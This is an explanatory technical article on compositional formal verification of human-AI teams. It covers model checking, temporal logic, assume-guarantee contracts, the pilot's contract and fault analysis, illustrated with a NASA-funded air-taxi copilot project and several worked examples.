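# Compositional formal verification of human-AI teams: what can be proved about rule-based and learned agents

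## Model checking, and the difference between a rule-based and a learned agent

Compositional formal verification of a human-AI team is a way of proving that a person and an AI agent, working together, will always meet a stated requirement. It is formal because engineers describe the system and the requirement in a logical language, and a program checks by mathematical proof whether the system satisfies the requirement. It is compositional because the proof has separate parts for each member of the team and for how they fit together. How much can be proved about the team depends heavily on whether the AI agent follows rules that people wrote or is a neural network or language model whose behaviour came from training.

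Much of the verification uses model checking. A model checker is a program that automatically searches every behaviour of a formal model and either proves a property or returns a counterexample, a run of the model in which the property fails. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France developed the idea independently in the early 1980s. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, they attribute part of the method's success to counterexamples. Most programs contain errors, and a run that leads straight to the fault is a great help in fixing it. Some engineers use model checkers only to find these counterexamples.

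Model checking covers every run of the model, not just the runs that somebody thought to test. But the proof is about the model, so it doesn't cover anything the real aircraft does that the model leaves out.

### An air-taxi copilot

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues designed a copilot for an air taxi (*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, 2021) in a project that carried the method from first requirements to checked software. NASA funded it as one of three projects on new divisions of labour between people and machines in aircraft. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) dates the project from February 2021 to March 2023 and describes the service the researchers had in mind, in which the AW609, a large aircraft with vertical takeoff, would carry passengers between the countryside and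 the city centre with a qualified airline pilot on board. The flying took place in a simulator.

The pilot is in command, sets the goals, judges whether a landing area is safe, and can overrule the copilot's verdict on a sensor. The software copilot monitors the flight, reports any change in a sensor's reliability, and offers routes to other landing sites. This arrangement is modelled on crew resource management, the teamwork training that airlines give two-pilot crews. The habit of waiting for an acknowledgement after passing on information and the rule that one person has the last word both come from that training.

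The aircraft gets its position from a GPS receiver, a Lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which tracks movement from acceleration and rotation. In the unreliable-sensor scenario, the aircraft flies among tall buildings, which degrade the GPS signal. The copilot detects that the GPS position differs from the Lidar and IMU positions, works out the correct position without the GPS, and notifies the pilot. The pilot either acknowledges that the GPS is unreliable or rejects the copilot's interpretation.

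In the aborted-landing scenario, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad while preparing to land and calls off the landing, which brings up a rerouting checklist. The copilot repeats the GPS warning and the correct position, calculates routes to other sites, and presents the best one with its reasons. The pilot can accept that route or ask for alternatives and choose among them. The researchers chose the two scenarios so that the copilot detects trouble first in one and the pilot does in the other.

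### States, traces and properties

A formal model describes a system using variables, such as which sensor the copilot is using, whether the GPS is reliable, and what the pilot last answered. A state assigns a value to every variable. A transition is a step the model allows from one state to another. A state may have several possible transitions, because the pilot might agree or disagree and a sensor might fail or keep working. A trace is the sequence of states in one run of the system. The state space is the set of all states the model can reach.

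Requirements are usually about how things change along a trace, which ordinary logic has no convenient way to express. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for the purpose. Five operators go a long way:

- **Always** (written G, for "globally"): a condition holds in every state of the trace. "Always, the throttle setting is at most 1.0."
- **Eventually** (F): a condition holds now or in some later state. "Eventually, the aircraft is on the ground."
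- **Next** (X): a condition holds one step later. "If the pilot agrees that the GPS is unreliable, then in the next state the copilot is using another sensor."
- **Until** (U): one condition holds at every step up to the point where another comes true. "The GPS stays in use until the pilot agrees to drop it."
- **Previously** (prev): a condition held one step earlier. "If the pilot is answering an alert, the alert was on in the previous state."

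The operators can be nested. "Always, if the GPS error is over the limit, then eventually the copilot marks the sensor as unreliable" has an "eventually" inside an "always", and Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked a property of exactly this form. "Until" is easy to misread. Its standard definition requires the second condition to come true at some point, so the "until" example above is false of any flight on which the pilot never agrees, even if the GPS stays in use the whole way. English speakers often mean the weaker version, in which the GPS may stay in use for ever.

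A model satisfies a formula of this kind when all its traces do. Such formulas can't express requirements about what could happen, such as "from any state, it is possible to restart the system". Branching-time logics, a related family, express these by adding operators for "along all futures" and "along some future".

Safety properties rule out something bad, and liveness properties require something good to happen eventually. A trace that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable step, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. For example, if the throttle must never exceed 1.0, a flight has broken the rule once it does. No finite stretch of a trace can break a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen. Even after an hour of silence, "the pilot eventually answers" may still come true. Adding a deadline, as in "the pilot answers within ten seconds", turns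 the requirement into a safety property, because a violation can be identified as soon as the ten seconds have passed. Someone monitoring a running system can therefore detect a violation of the ten-second rule, but can never detect one of the version without a deadline.

### A search, step by step

A toy model of a copilot has three yes-or-no variables: whether the GPS is wrong, whether the pilot has agreed to drop it, and whether the copilot is using it. The GPS can go wrong at any step and then stays wrong. Once it is wrong, the pilot may agree at any later step, or never, and does not withdraw the agreement. In a first draft of the software, the copilot drops the GPS one step after it goes wrong. The requirement is a safety property: whenever the copilot is not using the GPS, the pilot has agreed to drop it.

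| State | GPS wrong? | Pilot agreed? | GPS in use? | Next states, first draft | Next states, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | no | no | yes | A, B | A, B |
| B | yes | no | yes | C, D | B, E |
| C | yes | no | no | requirement fails here | unreachable |
| D | yes | yes | no | D | D |
| E | yes | yes | yes | unreachable | D |

The checker begins at A and lists the states that can come next, which are A again or B. It has already visited A, so it moves on to B and finds C and D. It tests the requirement in each new state, and the requirement fails in C because the GPS is out of use and the pilot has not agreed. The checker stops and returns the trace A, B, C. From this trace, an engineer can see at once that the copilot's rule is missing a condition on the pilot's answer.

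Suppose the engineer changes the copilot's rule so that it drops the GPS only if the GPS is wrong and the pilot has agreed. Now B leads back to itself or to E, E leads to D, and D leads only to itself, so there are no new states to visit. Of the eight combinations of values, four are reachable, and the GPS is out of use only in D, where the pilot has agreed. This proves that the GPS is never out of use without the pilot's agreement, however long the trace, because every trace stays within those four states.

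The model with the corrected copilot, however, fails a liveness property, which requires that whenever the GPS is wrong, it is eventually out of use. The checker returns the trace A, B, B, B and so on, in which the pilot never agrees. (In a finite model, a liveness property that fails always has a counterexample of this kind, a path that ends in a loop.) The copilot's rule is hardly the cause of the failure. An engineer could let the copilot act alone, which would take away the pilot's final authority, or could assume that the pilot always answers eventually and not count a refusal as the copilot's failure. A result about the team may therefore need an assumption about the person, even in a model this small.

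### State explosion

Real models have too many states to list in a table. A model with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible states, which is 1,024 for ten variables and about a million for twenty. For three hundred variables it is roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Numeric variables add states even faster, since a single 32-bit altitude reading has over four billion possible values. Combining components multiplies their states, so a system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states, and five components with 100 states each can have ten billion.

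This growth is called state explosion. For one common branching-time logic, the search time grows only in proportion to the number of states and transitions multiplied by the length of the formula, so the difficulty comes from the number of states. Emerson and colleagues point out that no method can avoid this problem in the worst case if a standard conjecture of complexity theory is true.

Checkers that store states one at a time can handle about a million. Symbolic checkers postpone the state explosion by working with formulas that stand for whole sets of states. The formula "the GPS is wrong" covers half of all combinations of values, however many other variables the model has, and the checker computes what can follow from all of them together. In 1987 Ken McMillan realized that binary decision diagrams, a compact format for such formulas, would make this practical. Researchers then verified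 examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised the count past 10¹²⁰. Bounded model checking instead writes "some trace of k steps violates the property" as one large formula and gives it to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. For a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells, the formula had four million variables, and the solver found the shortest bug, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. When the solver finds nothing, that rules out only violations of the length it tried, so a full proof needs a further argument such as induction. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers add arithmetic on whole and real numbers, so a checker can treat altitude as a quantity with infinitely many values without listing them. The copilot study used SMT-based tools for both the team and the copilot.

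These gains only postpone the problem, because they depend on regularity in the system. For example, the decision diagram for the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows exponentially under any variable ordering.

The other remedy is abstraction, which merges states that differ only in details the property does not involve. If every step of the detailed model has a counterpart in the simpler one, any property of the form "along all futures" that holds of the simpler model also holds of the detailed one. But merging states can create traces that the detailed model lacks, so a counterexample from an abstraction may be spurious and has to be replayed on the detailed model before anyone acts on it.

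### What a verifier can read off an agent

Model checking requires a faithful model to search. For Sifakis, a model is faithful if a checkable relation ties it to the real system, so that whatever is true of the model is also true of the system. Hardware engineers can generate such a model fairly easily from the circuit description. Software is harder because someone must first define exactly what each construct of the programming language means. For an AI agent, the difficulty depends on the agent's internal structure.

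A rule-based agent decides by condition-action rules or plans that people have written. The air-taxi copilot, for example, follows rules that its designers wrote in the agent language Soar. One rule proposes the takeoff action if the copilot is in its takeoff state, the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. A verifier can read from such a rule which variables matter, exactly when the rule applies, and what changes when it does. This information makes up most of a transition, and the whole set of rules gives the copilot's part of the state space. The rules can be wrong, but because they are written as text, somebody can find the faulty line and correct it.

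A learned agent makes decisions using parameters set by training. In a neural network, these parameters are numerical weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results, applies a simple function and passes the number on. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect the weights, which determine the agent's behaviour as exactly as rules would. But a verifier cannot read from them a condition such as "alert the pilot when the GPS is off by this much", because no single weight, or small group of weights identifiable in advance, represents it. To find out when the network will raise an alert, the verifier has to run it on particular inputs or reason about the entire computation. A large language model has billions of weights, and its input can be almost any text.

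The copilot project shows the difference on a small scale. In an extended version, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to fit the copilot's alerts about position errors to a pilot's preferences. Neogi and colleagues report that after about 35 trials the preference for alerting had settled around 1.70 and the preference for not alerting around −1.60. A verifier can see which number is larger but can't tell from the numbers alone what in the training produced them. They could also have come out differently, since the result was sensitive to the initial values. These two numbers at least belonged to rules that people had written, whereas the numbers in a neural network have no such rules attached.

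### The two obligations

The argument about a team begins with contracts. A contract is a pair of statements about a component: what it assumes of its surroundings, and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. The copilot's contract might guarantee that the sensor in use never changes without the pilot's agreement, and the pilot's that every alert gets an answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put two "ifs" in front of their conclusion: the team has the desired properties if the copilot satisfies its requirements and if the pilot does too. Whoever makes the argument therefore has two obligations:

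1. Prove the team property from the contracts.
2. Show that each member keeps its contract.

Dividing the work this way also limits state explosion. If a model of the pilot has a thousand states and a model of the copilot has a million, the combined model can have a billion. Verifying them separately involves one model of a thousand states and one of a million, plus a check on the contracts, which can be far smaller than either model.

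The proof from the contracts does not depend on how the copilot makes decisions, so it applies equally to rule-based and learned copilots. The kind of agent matters when engineers must show that the copilot satisfies its contract. A model checker can often verify this exhaustively for a rule-based copilot but usually cannot for a neural network or a language model, so engineers need other evidence for those.

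The pilot fits neither the rule-based nor the learned case. Davis's *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* lists the project's tasks as specifying the roles, verifying the team and verifying the copilot, but not verifying the pilot. The researchers concede that nobody can place requirements on a human as such. They treat the pilot's contract as a description of expected behaviour, which engineers can compare with what people do in a simulator.

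## Proving a team property from its members' contracts

The first obligation is to prove the team property from the contracts. This is difficult because each contract depends on an assumption, usually about the other member.

### The basic rule

Proofs of this kind use a formula with three parts, written ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. M stands for one component, P for the property that the system should have, and A for what the component assumes of its surroundings. The formula is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh, in *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, give the simplest rule for two components. It has two premises:

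1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: in any system that satisfies A, M₁ ensures P.
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ satisfies A in any surroundings at all.

If both hold, M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

For example, let M₁ be the copilot and M₂ the pilot, and suppose a working spare sensor is always available. P might be the property that a sensor reported as faulty stays in use after the next step only if the pilot objects, and A might be the assumption that the pilot answers every report at the next step. A omits everything else the pilot does, such as making radio calls and choosing a landing site, so checking premise 1 involves far fewer states than checking the copilot combined with a full model of the pilot.

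The rule is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false. Suppose the pair had a run that violated P. M₂'s part in that run is a run of M₂, so by premise 2 it satisfies A. M₁ was therefore working in a system that satisfied A, and by premise 1, P holds in every such system, so the run cannot exist. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves soundness in a similar way for communicating programs. It also proves that the rule is complete, meaning that whenever the pair satisfies P, some assumption makes both premises true. M₂ itself can always serve as A, but premise 1 is then the original problem, so the rule saves work only if somebody finds an A much simpler than M₂.

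Cliff Jones published an early version of this reasoning for parallel programs in 1983, and Pnueli put assumptions and guarantees into temporal logic in 1984. For years afterwards people had to think of the assumptions themselves, which limited the method's use. Giannakopoulou and colleagues, working at NASA's Ames Research Center, automated the search. A learning algorithm proposes an A. If premise 1 fails, A is too weak, and the counterexample helps to strengthen it. If premise 2 fails, the program works out whether the pair really violates P or whether A is just stronger than necessary, in which case it weakens A and tries again. The loop always terminates. (A related algorithm computes the weakest assumption directly.)

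The researchers' test on the control software of K9, an experimental Mars rover, shows that a hidden assumption can make the proof fail even when the property holds. The algorithm produced a six-state assumption, A, from the design models, and the researchers used it to check the code. After they fixed a bug, the property held for the two program threads together, but premise 1 failed. At the developer's request, the design model had included a second assumption, that one thread would always hold a lock while using a shared variable. This assumption was missing from A. Once the researchers added it, both premises held.

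### Refining and combining contracts

A component meets a contract (A, G) if every run of the component that satisfies A also satisfies G. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. More exactly, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A implies A′, and "G′ if A′" implies "G if A". Any component that meets (A′, G′) then also meets (A, G). For instance, a pilot who answers within one step also meets a contract that allows two. Engineers can therefore replace one copilot with another without repeating the team proof if the new copilot's contract refines the old one's.

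Composition combines the contracts of several connected components into one. The combined contract guarantees that all the members' guarantees hold, each with its condition attached ("G₁ if A₁"). Its assumption is the least restrictive condition that, together with each member's guarantee, gives the other member what it assumes, so the surroundings have to supply only what the members don't supply to each other. The standard theory, which *Pacti* (2023) summarises, has a separate operation for merging two contracts on the same component, such as one for timing and one for function.

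The first obligation is to show that the composition of the members' contracts refines the team's contract. *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models* (Cofer, 2012) gives a small numerical example from the early days of AGREE, the Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment, which Cofer's group at Rockwell Collins built to prove such refinements. One component, here called X, feeds a second, Y, and an adder sums their outputs.

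| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| X | input below 20 | output below twice its input |
| Y | input below 20 | output below its input plus 15 |
| Adder | nothing | output equals the sum of its two inputs |
| Whole system | input below 10 | output below 50 |

All values here are whole numbers, so the system's input is at most 9. X's assumption therefore holds, and X's output is at most 17. That is below 20, so Y's assumption holds too, and Y's output is at most 31. The adder's output is then at most 48, which proves the system's guarantee. The proof doesn't depend on how X turns its input into its output.

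If the values can be fractions, the proof fails, even though the wording of the contracts is unchanged. An input of 9.9 allows X to output 19.7 and Y to output 34.6, which add up to 54.3. This total violates the system's contract even though all three components satisfy theirs. The fault is in the contracts, so an engineer would have to tighten one of them or accept a higher limit.

### When each member relies on the other

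In the numerical example the data flows in one direction, but a pilot and a copilot exchange information both ways, and each may assume that the other behaves correctly. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) points out that the basic rule can't handle such mutual assumptions, because premise 2 gives M₂ no assumption to rely on.

Using each member's guarantee to discharge the other's assumption, that is, show it to be true, can lead to a false conclusion. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. Two components each assume that their input is positive and guarantee that their output is positive, and each one's output is the other's input. These contracts don't prove that the outputs are positive. If both outputs are −1, each component has received a negative input, so its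 contract requires nothing of it and still holds. The mistake is to treat each guarantee as unconditional when it applies only if the input is positive.

The argument works with a delay, where each component's guarantee at any step depends only on what it received from the other at earlier steps. At the first step there are no earlier inputs, so both outputs must be positive unconditionally. If both outputs have been positive up to some step, both assumptions have held up to then, so both outputs are also positive at the next step. By induction, they are always positive.

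AGREE allows slightly more than this. It places the components in a fixed order, and when it has to prove that a component's assumption holds at some step, it can use only the following:

- the assumptions of the whole system, at this step and all earlier ones
- the guarantees of every component, at earlier steps
- the guarantees, at this step, of components that come before this one in the order

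Reasoning within a single step cannot be circular, because a circular chain would have to go backwards in the order of the components. In Cofer's 2012 version, the user had to choose where to break a loop, usually at a time delay. By 2015, AGREE ordered the components automatically.

The induction works for safety properties because a violation has a first step, and before that step every member had met its guarantee. It doesn't work for liveness properties, because no single step violates them. Suppose the copilot guarantees that it will eventually propose a route if the pilot eventually names a destination, and the pilot guarantees to name a destination eventually if the copilot eventually proposes a route. If both wait forever, both assumptions are false, so both contracts hold, but no route is ever proposed. A delay doesn't help, because at every step both could still act later.

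One way to avoid circular reasoning is to order the liveness properties so that some member has to act first whatever the others do. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) traces this to a rule by Stark for sets of liveness properties without circular dependencies. McMillan later found a rule that permits some circular arguments about liveness. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) covers operations on contracts whose assumptions and guarantees each combine a starting condition, a condition that always holds, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. For a cockpit, deadlines are simpler, because "the pilot answers at the next step" is a safety property and ordinary induction is enough.

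### Contracts that no component can keep

A team proof covers only traces in which every member keeps its contract. If the contracts contradict each other, no such traces exist, so every property holds vacuously and the checker reports success.

A partial contradiction is harder to notice. Backes and colleagues formalised the requirements of a flight control system in which four computers check one another. One required a computer to multiply an actuator command by 0 once that command had been marked as permanently failed. Another required it to multiply the command by 1 if its data link to the other computers had failed. The computer can't do both, so no trace of the model contains both failures at once. The team proof would still have covered flights with either failure alone, but not flights with both, which are the ones that most need a proof. Both the engineers who drafted the requirements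 and those who formalised them missed the conflict.

AGREE can check whether a contract is realizable, meaning that somebody could build a component that keeps it for any inputs that satisfy the assumption. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) defines this as a game in which the component needs a strategy that meets the guarantee in every play where its environment satisfies the assumption. A contract can be consistent without being realizable. For example, a contract with whole-number inputs and outputs might guarantee that the output is half the input. It is consistent because an input of 2 and an output of 1 satisfy it, but no component can keep it when the input is 3.

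Kind 2, one of the model checkers that Backes and colleagues used with AGREE, shows why a contract fails the check. It returns a trace that ends where no output is possible, with a set of conflicting requirements. According to Kind 2's *Contract Check*, the tool also tests whether any environment could satisfy the assumptions. That test matters most for the system as a whole, because AGREE has to prove the components' assumptions but takes the whole system's assumptions as given. If those contradict each other, any property can be proved from them.

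Contracts that pass when checked individually can still conflict when their components form a loop with no delay. One component might guarantee that its output is its input plus one, and another that its output equals its input. Both are easy to build, but if each feeds the other within the same step, the first component's output would have to be one more than itself, which is impossible.

In the flight control case, the experts who had written the requirements settled the conflict by giving the permanent failure precedence. Backes and colleagues found that when a requirement and the design disagreed, people often changed the requirement, and sometimes the design was right. But changing the requirement is also an easy way to make a proof succeed. Collins Aerospace (2025) claims that its AI assistant AGREE-Dog, which proposes repairs to contracts, shortens validation from days or weeks to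 minutes or hours. A checker can confirm that the repaired contracts prove the team property, but an engineer has to decide whether the repaired requirement is still the one the aircraft needs.

### The copilot proof

Bhattacharyya and colleagues described the air-taxi team in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard notation for the components of an embedded system and their connections. Their model has a pilot, a copilot, three position sensors (GPS, Lidar and IMU) and a sensor that detects weight on the wheels. The contracts are annotations on these components. AGREE translated the model into Lustre, a language for systems that run in steps, and passed the result to a model checker backed by an SMT solver.

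At each step one position sensor is active, meaning that the aircraft is using it, and the copilot may recommend a sensor for the next step. The researchers proved nine properties of the team:

1. The pilot responds when the copilot reports a sensor as unreliable.
2. The GPS is never the only reliable sensor.
3. The Lidar is never the only reliable sensor.
4. The IMU is never the only reliable sensor.
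5. Unless the active sensor becomes unreliable, the copilot recommends keeping it.
6. If the pilot agrees that the active sensor is unreliable and the copilot has recommended another, the recommended sensor becomes active.
7. If the pilot disagrees, the active sensor stays the same.
8. If an unreliable sensor is active, then the pilot disagreed with the copilot's assessment, or the sensor became unreliable at this step, or no sensor was reliable at the previous step.
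9. The active sensor is always one of the sensors on board.

These properties vary a good deal in what they add. Property 1 restates the pilot's contract. Properties 2 to 4 follow from the model's definition of "reliable", and properties 6 and 7 are close to the copilot's own rule for changing sensors. Property 8 depends on both members, so it is the best example of a theorem about the team.

Under the pilot's contract for the GPS, the pilot agrees or disagrees if and only if the copilot reported the GPS as unreliable in the previous step. Under the copilot's contract, the active sensor stays the same unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and the copilot had recommended a replacement. The proof also depends on the rule that the copilot recommends a reliable sensor whenever there is one.

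Now suppose the GPS is active and unreliable at step n. If it was still reliable at step n − 1, or if no sensor was reliable at that step, property 8 follows directly. The remaining case is that the GPS was already unreliable at step n − 1 and another sensor was reliable.

| What follows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| At step n the pilot either agrees or disagrees. | Pilot's contract, since the copilot reported the GPS as unreliable at step n − 1 |
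| At step n − 1 the copilot recommended a sensor other than the GPS. | Copilot's rule for recommendations, since the GPS was unreliable and another sensor was reliable |
| The GPS was already active at step n − 1. | Copilot's rule for changing sensors, since a change can only be to the recommended sensor |
| The pilot did not agree at step n. | The same rule, since agreement would have made the recommended sensor active |
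| The pilot disagreed at step n. | The first and fourth lines together |

The first step has no previous step. The formula treats every sensor as reliable before the start, so property 8 holds automatically at the first step.

The proof needs the pilot's contract, though it uses it only once, in its first line. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the model in which the pilot may stay silent, and there property 8 failed within two steps.

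The contracts also contain the delay that keeps this loop sound. The copilot's choice of sensor at step n depends on the pilot's answer at step n, but that answer depends on what the copilot reported at step n − 1. All nine properties are also safety properties, since none refers to a step later than the current one.

Getting this far exposed errors in the contracts. The copilot's rule for recommending a sensor had misplaced parentheses, and the pilot's contract had the pilot choosing a landing site one step too late. The researchers' copilot software also failed the second obligation. It did not check that the new sensor was reliable before suggesting a switch, which broke the recommendation rule in the table's second line. The proof from the contracts was still valid, but it did not yet apply to that copilot.

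### What "reliable" means in the theorem

In the copilot's contract, a sensor counts as reliable if the position it reports is close enough, both horizontally and vertically, to the position from at least one of the other two sensors. How close it must be depends on the aircraft's height above the ground. A sensor can therefore count as reliable even when its position is wrong, as long as another sensor agrees with it.

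Suppose the Lidar and the IMU both drift 200 metres east while the GPS remains accurate. The Lidar and IMU agree, so both are reliable by this definition, and the GPS is unreliable because it agrees with neither. The copilot recommends the Lidar, the pilot trusts the copilot and agrees, and the aircraft switches from the one correct sensor to a wrong one. All nine properties hold throughout. Properties 2 to 4 only rule out having exactly one reliable sensor, and the model counts two here, although both are wrong.

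Property 8 is therefore a theorem about the copilot's assessment. None of the nine properties refers to the aircraft's true position. That suits the scenario in which tall buildings degrade only the GPS. Ganeriwala and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the Lidar and IMU are the better sensors in their version of the scenario, and that these can also be wrong.

Adding a contract for the sensors would connect the theorem to the true position. Suppose that a working sensor is always within 20 metres of the true position, that two sensors agree if they are within 30 metres of each other, and that at most one sensor is faulty at a time. Any two sensors that agree must then include a working one, which is within 20 metres of the true position, so the other is within 50 metres. Every reliable sensor would therefore be within 50 metres, and property 8 would limit when the team could fly using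 a sensor with a larger error. But showing that two sensors are never faulty at the same time takes evidence about the hardware and its common causes of failure, which model checking the pilot's and copilot's contracts can't provide.

Property 8 also allows an unreliable sensor to stay active for the whole flight if the pilot keeps disagreeing. This is deliberate, because the pilot has the final say. The theorem guarantees that, while a reliable alternative exists, the team won't keep using a suspect sensor unless the pilot has rejected the warning, rightly or wrongly.

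### What decomposition saves

AGREE proved the top-level contract of the four-computer flight control system in 7 seconds on a laptop, and the contract of the individual computers in 115 seconds. The method is therefore practical for a realistic avionics system, but Backes and colleagues did not report how long it takes to prove the whole system at once. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023) compared the two approaches in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, on the harder question of whether a group of agents has a strategy that is certain to achieve a goal when each agent sees only part of the situation. To answer it, the checker has to search possible strategies as well as possible states.

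In the main example, robots carry packages from a production line to a storage area. The researchers asked whether the robots could keep their batteries from running out until at least one package arrived. To split the problem, they guessed that the first robot could deliver a package alone, so the others only had to keep their own batteries from running out. They ran two algorithms, one that searches directly for a strategy and an approximation that sometimes gives no answer.

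| Robots, locations, starting energy | Whole model: states | Whole model: search | Whole model: approximation | In parts: states | In parts: search | In parts: approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 8,170 | under 0.01 s | 0.6 s, no answer | 1,356 | under 0.01 s | under 0.01 s, yes |
| 2, 3, 3 | 110,000 | 0.02 s | 13 s, no answer | 9,116 | under 0.01 s | 0.5 s, yes |
| 3, 2, 2 | 550,000 | timed out | timed out | 27,000 | under 0.01 s | 3 s, yes |
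| 3, 3, 3 | out of memory | – | – | 440,000 | under 0.01 s | 58 s, yes |
| 4, 2, 2 | out of memory | – | – | 520,000 | timed out | timed out |

With two robots, the direct search was fast on both the whole model and its separate parts. With three, it could not handle the whole model but still searched the parts in a fraction of a second. With four, neither approach worked. Splitting the problem also helped the approximation reach an answer, because it works much better for one agent than for a group.

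An earlier experiment shows more clearly how the benefit of splitting the model grows. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2022) models voters under pressure from somebody who can punish them. With four voters, the whole model had 279,000 states and the approximation took 30 seconds, while the split version had 7,889 states and took half a second. With five, the whole model had 6.43 million states and the analysis exceeded its two-hour limit, while the split version took 8 seconds. Each extra voter multiplied the number of states by about 23 in the whole model and about 7 in the split version. The split version therefore still grew exponentially, and it reached the time limit at seven voters.

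Some team goals can't be split into goals for individual agents. In another of their examples, two trains share a tunnel, and a controller gives one of them a green light at a time. Together the trains can ensure that each goes through the tunnel again and again forever. Neither can ensure this alone, because the other might stop inside for good. The rule that checks each agent separately is sound, but it can't prove that the trains can do this together, whatever assumptions the engineer tries. Mikulski and colleagues therefore added a rule that checks small groups of agents together. For robots that had to work in pairs, the new rule reduced a four-robot model, on which verification had run out of memory, to 48,000 states. It didn't shrink the two-robot model, which had 3,409 states either way, because the pair was the whole team.

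## The human contract: what a proof may assume about the person

The second obligation, showing that each member keeps its contract, can't be fully met for the pilot. Training makes the right behaviour more likely, and cockpit design can make some wrong behaviour impossible, but neither proves that the pilot will keep the contract. The pilot's contract (the human contract) therefore remains an assumption, however rigorous the rest of the argument is.

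### What the pilot's contract requires

In the air-taxi model, the pilot must answer every alert with "agree" or "disagree" at the next step, and must not answer when there has been no alert. The contract doesn't require the answer to be right, so a pilot who agrees to every alert without looking at the instruments still satisfies it.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest two ways to support such a contract. One is to build it into the interface, for example by greying out the abort-landing option except during landing. A display could also hide the "agree" and "disagree" buttons until there is an alert, to prevent unprompted answers. But no display can make the pilot press a button, and the proof of property 8, which limits when an unreliable sensor can stay in use, depends on the pilot answering.

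The other way to support the contract is to put an operator in a simulator and compare their behaviour with it. This can reveal that an expectation is unrealistic, but it covers only the people and flights in the test. The researchers give the example of a pilot who is too busy to respond to an alert. Whether the contract is realistic also depends on how long a step lasts, since most pilots could respond within ten seconds but nobody could within a tenth of a second.

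### The silent pilot

Ganeriwala and colleagues examined what happens when the pilot doesn't answer an alert. They used AMASE (Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering), a tool that extends AGREE by letting engineers add faults to components. The fault they added makes the pilot's response neutral, neither "agree" nor "disagree", while the alert is on.

With this fault enabled, two team requirements failed. One was that the pilot responds to alerts, which a silent pilot violates. The other was property 8, for which AMASE returned a two-step counterexample. Its error levels come from a scale with four ranges: normal, level 1, level 2 and safety, the most serious.

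| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Active sensor | GPS | GPS |
| Copilot's assessment of the GPS | unreliable | unreliable |
| GPS error | level 1 | level 2 |
| GPS reliable one step earlier? | yes | no |
| Reliable sensor available one step earlier? | yes | yes |
| Sensor recommended one step earlier | GPS | Lidar |
| Pilot's response | neutral | neutral |
| Property 8 | holds | fails |

At step 0, the copilot finds the GPS unreliable and recommends the Lidar. The pilot doesn't have to answer yet, because there was no earlier alert. Property 8 holds because, in the model, the GPS counts as reliable before step 0, so it has only just become unreliable.

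At step 1, the pilot should answer but stays silent. The copilot may change sensors only if the pilot agrees, so it keeps using the GPS. Property 8 allows the copilot to keep using the GPS in three cases, but none of them applies, because the pilot hasn't disagreed, the GPS was already unreliable at step 0, and a reliable sensor was available then.

The copilot satisfies its contract throughout. The problem is the design, which treats silence the same as a refusal even though a silent pilot may not have noticed the alert. Davis lists a delayed response among the other faults the project analysed with AMASE. An answer at step 2 would come too late for property 8 to hold.

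### Switching after five seconds

Ganeriwala and colleagues also describe a copilot that switches from the unreliable sensor to a reliable one on its own if the pilot doesn't respond within five seconds and the error is "within a safety threshold". They use almost the same words for the most serious range of errors, in which the copilot must always raise an alert. If they mean the same range, the new rule doesn't remove the counterexample, because its errors are only at levels 1 and 2. They tested autonomous switching in a flight simulator but don't report a new proof of property 8.

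Under the new rule, the copilot can no longer guarantee that the sensor never changes without the pilot's agreement. Instead, it must measure the five seconds correctly, recognise an answer that arrives just before the deadline, and switch only to a sensor that is reliable at that moment. The earlier copilot software skipped that last check, but the pilot could still reject a bad recommendation. With automatic switching, a bad recommendation takes effect if the pilot doesn't respond in time.

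A pilot who wants to keep the GPS now has five seconds to say so. If the Lidar and IMU have drifted together and the GPS is right, a busy pilot who misses the alert will fly on a wrong sensor without having agreed to it. The five-second rule therefore helps when a pilot misses a correct alert, but it makes a false alert more dangerous.

### Inserting errors into a task model

Silence is only one of the errors a pilot could make, and the engineers had to think of it themselves. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) generate errors automatically in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*. They start from a task model, which divides a job into activities and then into single actions, such as pressing a key, and states when each activity may start, repeat and finish. Engineers often already write such models when they design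 procedures and training.

Their program changes every action so that the simulated person can perform it correctly, skip it, repeat it, or do something else instead or as well. A counter limits the number of errors in each run. Without this limit, the person could do anything, and the task model would serve no purpose.

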